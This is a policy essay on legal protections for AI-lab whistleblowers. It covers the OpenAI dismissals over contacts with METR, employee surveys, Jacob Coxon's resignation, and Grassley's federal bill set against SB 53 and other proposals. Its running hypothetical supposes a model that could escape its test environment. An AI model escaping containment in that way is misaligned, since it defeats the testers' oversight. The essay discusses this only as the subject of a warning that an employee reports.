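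- Korbak says he tried to follow OpenAI's policies on dealing with METR, which the company was still writing as the investigation went on. He says managers told him, aloud and never in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote on X.
- Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything, kept his managers informed and understood that senior people supported the work.
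- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove it, that IT failed to do so, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message she told the executive within minutes.

All three deny leaking to The Information. OpenAI's records could presumably confirm or refute much of this, but outsiders can't see them. Both sides may also be partly right. If a company is writing its rules during an unprecedented investigation, an employee and a manager can sincerely disagree about whether a conversation is part of the job or a breach.

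Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said it looked as though OpenAI was firing whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said he had no firm opinion on the firings, because he did not know what the three fired employees had shared or with whom. But as he reads existing law, it protects whistleblowers in California only when they go to the government or law enforcement, or speak up inside the company (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). He knew of no law that protects disclosures to an outside safety group, and added that there probably shouldn't be one.

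Bullock's reading matches the recipients listed in section 1102.5 and SB 53. It also makes the dismissals an awkward example for Gibson's main argument. Even if legislators had abolished the violation requirement, the law would not have protected what the researchers told METR, because METR is neither their employer nor a government body. A legal claim would have to rest on something they said internally, perhaps Balesni's discussions with board members and executives, and they would have to show that it contributed to their dismissal. They do not claim this in their letter, where they present themselves as people doing their jobs.

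The dismissals are better evidence for her point about fear. Korbak and colleagues write that people they worked with are now afraid to speak, and that if conduct which was normal last month is grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". They are hardly neutral, and nobody has measured the effect, but it doesn't depend on who is right about the firings. Employees who see three colleagues dismissed and don't know which rule they broke will sensibly avoid doing anything similar. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish the details of a personnel case, but it could publish the rule, as the letter requests.

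### Evidence about everyone else

Wilson and colleagues quote responses from an anonymous survey of AI employees. One respondent expected that using official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another thought that reporting to the government "would have breached the confidentiality agreements I'd signed". The second response supports Gibson's claim about NDAs most directly, because it suggests that an NDA can deter employees even when it can't be enforced. Companies often cannot enforce an NDA against someone who reports a crime to the authorities, so the respondent may well have been wrong.

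The survey is hard to assess. AIWI ran it under its former name, OAISIS, and its founder, Karl Koch, co-wrote the paper. The paper gives no sample size. It said full results would follow within months, but AIWI does not appear to have published them. AIWI's campaign post *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* attributes the remark about subtle consequences to interviews with insiders, so it isn't clear how AIWI collected it. AIWI has also invited employees of six leading labs to take an anonymous survey it developed with Coventry University, and promises a report.

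AIWI also concluded from its interviews that many employees do not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One insider quoted in the campaign post felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. An employee who does not know how to report a concern might stay silent even if retaliation were impossible.

Fear of speaking up is also common outside AI. In Outten & Golden's *Trust @Work* (2026), a survey of more than 1,000 Americans, 33% said that fear of negative consequences would stop them from reporting problems at work. The law firm represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in the result, but the figure is still a reason for caution. Without comparable numbers from the AI labs, nobody can tell whether their employees are more afraid to speak up than other workers.

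The "Right to Warn" letter provides a small piece of harder evidence. Seven of its 13 signatories gave their names, and only one of those, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, still worked at the company he was warning about. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. But signing did not end the careers of Nanda, who still leads a research team at DeepMind, or of two named former OpenAI employees who now work at Anthropic.

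### Jacob Coxon's warning

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. In October he testified before the New York City Council that the companies were "extremely reckless given the stakes", according to Digital Journal's *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026).

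Coxon's position was unusual, so his case is weaker evidence against the idea that AI employees can't speak than it first appears. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and that shares there vest after six, so he left with none (Mills (2026), in *Scoop*). He gave up money by leaving, but Anthropic could no longer dismiss him and he had no vested shares there for it to threaten. He still owned equity in OpenAI, which he criticised just as harshly, though OpenAI's 2024 promise not to cancel vested shares may have made that easier.

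Coxon also revealed very little. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, and that he feared what the pressure to race would lead to. His fear is an opinion about the industry's future, and NDAs and trade-secret law don't usually forbid opinions. Someone who tried to show that a particular model had failed a particular test would face much more legal risk than he did.

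Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is a better counterexample because he did not resign. He replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Fortune reports that two current employees publicly agreed with Coxon. So at least one leading lab has senior staff who feel able to criticise it openly.

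Anthropic's contracts may be part of the reason. AIWI reports that in January 2026 the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 for explicitly promising that neither kind of agreement can stop employees from blowing the whistle about safety. OpenAI and Google each got 7, and Meta and xAI got 0.

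## The protections Gibson asks for and the disputes over them

A company can withdraw a promise like Anthropic's, so Gibson and her co-authors want Congress to put the protections into law. Wilson and colleagues set out seven requirements, which all five authors share:

1. Employees could report anything they reasonably believe breaks a state or federal law, poses a "significant risk to public welfare" or violates the company's public commitments. No company policy could stop them.
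2. Employers could not retaliate, whether the employee told a manager or the government. Once the employee had made a basic case, the employer would have to prove that it acted for unrelated reasons. Employees could also refuse work that they reasonably believed was illegal or posed a significant risk to the public.
3. The law would also protect contractors, subcontractors, interns, unpaid advisers, board members and anyone who helps a whistleblower, for example by finding them a lawyer.
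4. Companies could not use NDAs, arbitration clauses or other contract terms to block a protected disclosure.
5. Whistleblowers could show trade secrets to oversight bodies when they warn of a significant risk, as well as when they suspect a violation.
6. If the Department of Labor had not decided a retaliation complaint within 180 days, the whistleblower could take it to federal court.
7. Companies would have to tell employees about these rights.

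Under these rules, the California engineer who thinks a model could escape from its test environment could tell a government agency that the environment was dangerous, attach the diagram and refuse to start the test. She would not need to link her concern to a computer crime. A colleague who put her in touch with Psst would also be protected.

### John Barnett and the 180-day rule

The demand for a route to federal court comes from aviation law. AIR21, which Congress passed in 2000, protects airline and aircraft workers who report safety violations. Workers who face retaliation have 90 days to complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor. Wilson and colleagues admire the provision that lets workers refuse a task they reasonably believe would break aviation rules, but they think the enforcement is far too slow.

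The paper's example of a stalled complaint is that of John Barnett, a former quality manager at Boeing. OSHA took nearly four years to investigate it. Another three years passed before lawyers questioned him under oath, and he took his own life on the third day of questioning. AIR21 gives whistleblowers no right to move a stalled complaint to a federal trial court. Sarbanes-Oxley does, after 180 days, and the paper proposes the same right for AI whistleblowers. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* adds that a jury, rather than a single judge, would hear the case in court.

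The rule would let a whistleblower leave a slow queue for court, but courts are also slow. More than a year after Baig sued Meta, they were still arguing about whether his complaint stated a valid claim. An engineer with no salary might find that wait nearly as hard as the queue.

Ten more Boeing employees came forward after a second whistleblower, Joshua Dean, died. Wilson and colleagues also argue that the Boeing whistleblowers did not know about one another, which made it easier for the company to dismiss each of them. That is a good argument for Psst's Safe, but a statute can do little to connect whistleblowers beyond protecting the people who introduce them.

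### How the AI Whistleblower Protection Act compares

The paper endorses Senator Chuck Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) and urges Congress to pass it quickly. The bill meets only some of the seven demands.

| The paper's demand | What the bill provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of lawbreaking, significant risks and broken public commitments | Reports of federal violations, of failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger, and of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI | Half met |
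| A ban on retaliation, with the burden of proof on the employer, and a right to refuse dangerous work | A broad ban with AIR21's burdens of proof, but no right to refuse | Mostly met |
| Protection for contractors, interns, unpaid advisers, board members and helpers | Protection for current and former employees and independent contractors | Half met |
| No use of NDAs or arbitration clauses to block protected disclosures | No contract can waive the bill's rights, and no arbitration clause can delay a claim | Met |
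| Trade secrets shared with oversight bodies | Nothing | Omitted |
| Federal court after 180 days | Federal court after 180 days, with a jury | Met |
| Notice of rights | Nothing | Omitted |

The provision on security lapses is a useful addition. An employee who sees that the company guards its models badly could report it without naming a law or showing that anyone might get hurt.

The bill's silence on trade secrets could leave the engineer unprotected. The bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, and existing trade-secret immunity covers only reports of suspected violations of law. If she sends her diagram to an agency to warn of a danger that breaks no law, the company could argue that she disclosed a trade secret unlawfully and so loses the bill's protection. She might win that argument, but the paper's fifth demand would prevent it from arising.

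The bill covers only violations of federal law. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point out that states are writing AI rules faster than Congress is. An employee who reported a breach of SB 53 would have to rely on California law for protection. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to cover violations of state AI laws and protect employees who report to state regulators.

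The bill's procedure has two smaller problems. It adopts AIR21's rules for complaints to the Department of Labor, which appears to include the 90-day deadline. An employee who missed that deadline might never be able to sue, even though the bill allows several years to file a lawsuit. The bill also applies AIR21's burdens of proof to those complaints but, unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, does not explicitly apply them to lawsuits. A court would probably apply them anyway, but Congress could settle both points in a couple of sentences.

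The missing notice requirement is harder to explain, because it would cost companies almost nothing. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) includes employee notice in its guide to best practice. Yet the amendments Ganz and Koch proposed the same month, with Gitau and Sayidali, mention neither notice nor trade secrets.

### Where the federal proposals stand

Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with three Democrats and two other Republicans, and another Democrat, Elissa Slotkin, has since joined them. Two Californians, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Jay Obernolte, introduced a companion bill in the House. The tracking site BillTrack50 lists no Senate action since the bill was referred to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day Grassley introduced it. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will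 have to reintroduce it.

The bill has been delayed because Congress passes very little AI legislation, not because of open opposition. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, found no substantial pushback from industry by the middle of 2025 and thought the bill as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen. They noted that even some libertarian-minded commentators, such as Dean Ball and the investor Martin Casado, had reacted well to similar legislation in California. Objections to the whistleblower provisions themselves have remained hard to find since then.

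In June 2026 Grassley and his Democratic co-sponsor, Chris Coons, tried another route, an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress almost always passes. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the amendment's protections are nearly identical to those in Grassley's bill. They say it adds contractors, but the original bill already covers independent contractors. The Congressional Record (2026) shows that the Senate received the amendment on 24 June and ordered it "to lie on the table", as it did with more than 200 others that day, which means a senator can call it up. The Senate does not appear to have voted on it.

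Obernolte also has a rival proposal, the much broader Great American AI Act. That June he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft to gather comments before introducing it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office says the bill would protect employees and independent contractors who lawfully report "a violation of federal AI law". The remedies are good, including reinstatement and double back pay, but the protection again depends on reporting a violation.

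The draft would create new rules whose violations employees could report. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, and developers would have to report critical safety incidents to the government within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. But for three years the draft would also override state laws that specifically target AI model development. If that included SB 53's whistleblower provisions, California employees could lose their protection for warning of dangers that break no law, and get no federal equivalent. Gibson's supporters should therefore prefer Grassley's bill to the draft.

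*House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, reports that many observers expected the draft to fail because some companies and members of Congress opposed the package as a whole.

### How serious a danger must be

SB 53 protects only warnings of catastrophic risks. Almost everyone who has written about the federal bill wants a lower threshold, but they disagree about how much lower. Wilson and colleagues would protect reports of any significant risk to public welfare, which they define broadly to include harm to individuals and the environment. They accept that some employees will be honestly mistaken, because the alternative is to miss a disaster.

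Grassley's bill instead borrows the "substantial and specific danger" test from the law for federal employees. The best argument for this test is that judges already know how to use it. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after she told the Washington Post that understaffing endangered the public. In 2008 a federal appeals court said that her case depended on how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. She won her job back in 2011 without having to prove that a catastrophe was coming.

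The test would probably protect the engineer, who can point to a specific model, a specific test environment and a way out of it. It would do less for someone with Coxon's fear that companies are racing towards superintelligence. Bullock and Arnold expect it won't protect reports of "highly speculative future harms", and they think some limit is necessary because an overly broad law could let disgruntled employees pass technical secrets to competitors. That worry is weaker when the report goes to a government agency, but agencies have limited time, and a vague warning gives them nothing to investigate.

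The bill protects whistleblowers who report a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, but not those who report only the danger itself. Gitau and colleagues say no other federal whistleblower law has this requirement. They argue that whistleblowers would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic.

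Gitau and colleagues are right to want the phrase removed, though they overstate the burden a little. The bill also protects an employee who reasonably believes that the company failed to respond, so she would not have to prove that it did. A senator might want the phrase because a company that finds a danger and fixes it has done what everybody hoped. But if an engineer tells her manager about a flaw on the day she discovers it, the company hasn't yet had a chance to respond, so it hasn't failed to do so. The bill might then protect her only when she gives a second warning.

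### Whether broken promises should count

Wilson and colleagues would let employees report that a company had broken its public safety commitments, whether it made them on its website or at an international summit. Grassley's bill has no such provision. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, would also cover breaches of internal safety protocols. She thinks this would have covered many of the concerns employees have taken to the press, such as those about OpenAI's rushed tests of its GPT-4 Omni model in 2024.

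Both ideas are attractive because a broken promise is much easier to identify than a danger. An employee who knows that the company promised four weeks of testing and did one can compare the written promise with what happened, and does not have to estimate the odds of a disaster.

The obvious objection is that companies will promise less. A lab with a detailed protocol gives its staff many potential breaches to report, while a lab with two vague paragraphs gives them almost none. Internal protocols also change often, and some breaches are trivial. But a whistleblower law would not make the promises enforceable. A company would violate the law only if it punished someone for reporting a breach, so an honest company would have little reason to weaken its commitments. The objection is stronger against Luskin's version, because managers who want people to write down every precaution may not want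 each one to become grounds for a report to the government.

Much of this dispute would go away if Congress protected workers who report violations of state AI laws, as Gitau and colleagues propose, because a large developer that breaks its published framework already violates SB 53. This change would not cover promises made by smaller companies or promises that were never included in a framework.

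### Who may receive a disclosure

After the dismissals at OpenAI, Charlie Bullock doubted that the law should protect disclosures to outside safety groups, as Nolan reported. The protections proposed in Gibson's paper are close to his position. They cover reports made inside the company or to the government, and Wilson and colleagues would keep it illegal to give trade secrets to the press or the public.

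The case for that limit is practical. A government agency has a legal duty to protect secrets and some power to act on what it learns. A safety nonprofit may be excellent, but anyone can found one, so a law that protected disclosures to "safety groups" would have to define them. Without a good definition, the law could protect an employee who gave a lab's methods to a friend whose safety group was only a website.

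The argument against it is that the government may do nothing. One AI employee quoted in the paper thought anonymous disclosure to journalists might be the most effective approach for urgent concerns, but would have preferred a proper channel. OpenAI's retreat over its exit agreements supports this view, since a news article brought it about within days and a complaint to the SEC has not visibly achieved the same in more than two years.

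Gitau and colleagues, who include two of Gibson's 2025 co-authors but not Gibson herself, now want the law to protect some public disclosures. The protection would apply if the employee had already reported the concern and nobody had acted adequately within a reasonable time. It would also apply if she reasonably believed that the danger was imminent and serious, or that using official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or a cover-up. The proposal excludes classified information.

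They call direct disclosure to the public unprecedented in the United States. That is an overstatement, because Chambers won under federal employment law after speaking to a newspaper, although protecting such disclosure would be unusual for private companies. The exception for retaliation also looks too wide. If fear is as common in AI labs as Gibson believes, many employees could reasonably expect retaliation and skip the official channels. The proposal excludes classified information but not trade secrets or dangerous technical details. The exception for imminent danger is easier to defend, since an employee who thinks people may die next week can't wait for an agency to open a case.

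A better official channel would make the dispute less important. The Institute for Law & AI recommends a designated government office or hotline that can handle technical secrets securely, which Grassley's bill does not create. The bill lets employees go to Congress, the Attorney General or "a regulatory or law enforcement agency". But it's not clear that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that knows most about testing AI models, counts as a regulatory agency, because it mainly does voluntary work with companies. An engineer shouldn't have to settle that question before reporting a concern to the people most likely to understand it.

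### Whether the bills go far enough

Sayidali and colleagues welcome the federal proposals but name three remaining gaps. The first is that Grassley's bill would stop a company from using an NDA against a whistleblower who had already spoken, but not from making everyone sign one. They cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that sweeping NDAs deter employees who do not know the agreements are unenforceable.

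Gibson wants Congress to copy the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which makes it an offence to impose a silencing agreement even if nobody obeys it. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. Copying the rule is probably the most valuable change proposed, because it would help people who never consult a lawyer. Companies could comply by adding a clear exception to their contracts.

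The next gap is in protection for outside testers. Grassley's bill defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower, so it leaves out academics and volunteers who test models for free. It may also leave out the staff of an evaluation organisation, because the organisation pays them, not the lab. Gitau and colleagues worry about an evaluator who notices that a lab has reported only its flattering results. The lab can't fire the evaluator, but it can cut off their access to the model. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone to whom a company has given access under a written agreement.

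Sayidali and colleagues acknowledge that a lab needs to be able to suspend users who break its rules. A court would have to decide whether the lab withdrew access because of a breach or because of an awkward finding, but courts already make similar judgements about dismissals.

The last of the three gaps is equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. The bill offers double back pay, but courts disagree about whether that includes shares an employee has not yet earned, and they sometimes treat the value of those shares as too speculative. Shares in private labs are the hardest to value because they have no market price. Sayidali and colleagues would add a sentence to the bill that makes taking back equity unlawful retaliation.

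Gitau and colleagues propose a longer list of protections. They would presume retaliation if a company punished someone within 90 days of a disclosure, let whistleblowers keep their jobs while a case continues, and protect workers whose visas depend on their employer. A foreign engineer who loses her job may also have to leave the country, and money can't repair that harm.

The penalties Bullock and Arnold propose are harder to support. A company could pay up to 1% of its worldwide revenue for each violation, or $50 million on revenue of $5 billion. A manager who deliberately retaliated against someone for disclosing a substantial and specific danger could go to prison for up to five years, which would treat the typical case under this bill as an aggravated crime. Their best argument for the bill is that it costs honest companies almost nothing, but executives who have so far been quiet would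 probably object to prison terms.

Nobody has proposed a good way to pay AI whistleblowers. According to Bullock and Arnold, the SEC had awarded whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion by mid-2025. Luskin notes that Grassley's bill offers no awards, and explains that Congress usually creates them only when it also sets standards for an industry. If the danger is legal, reporting it also leads to no penalty that could fund an award.
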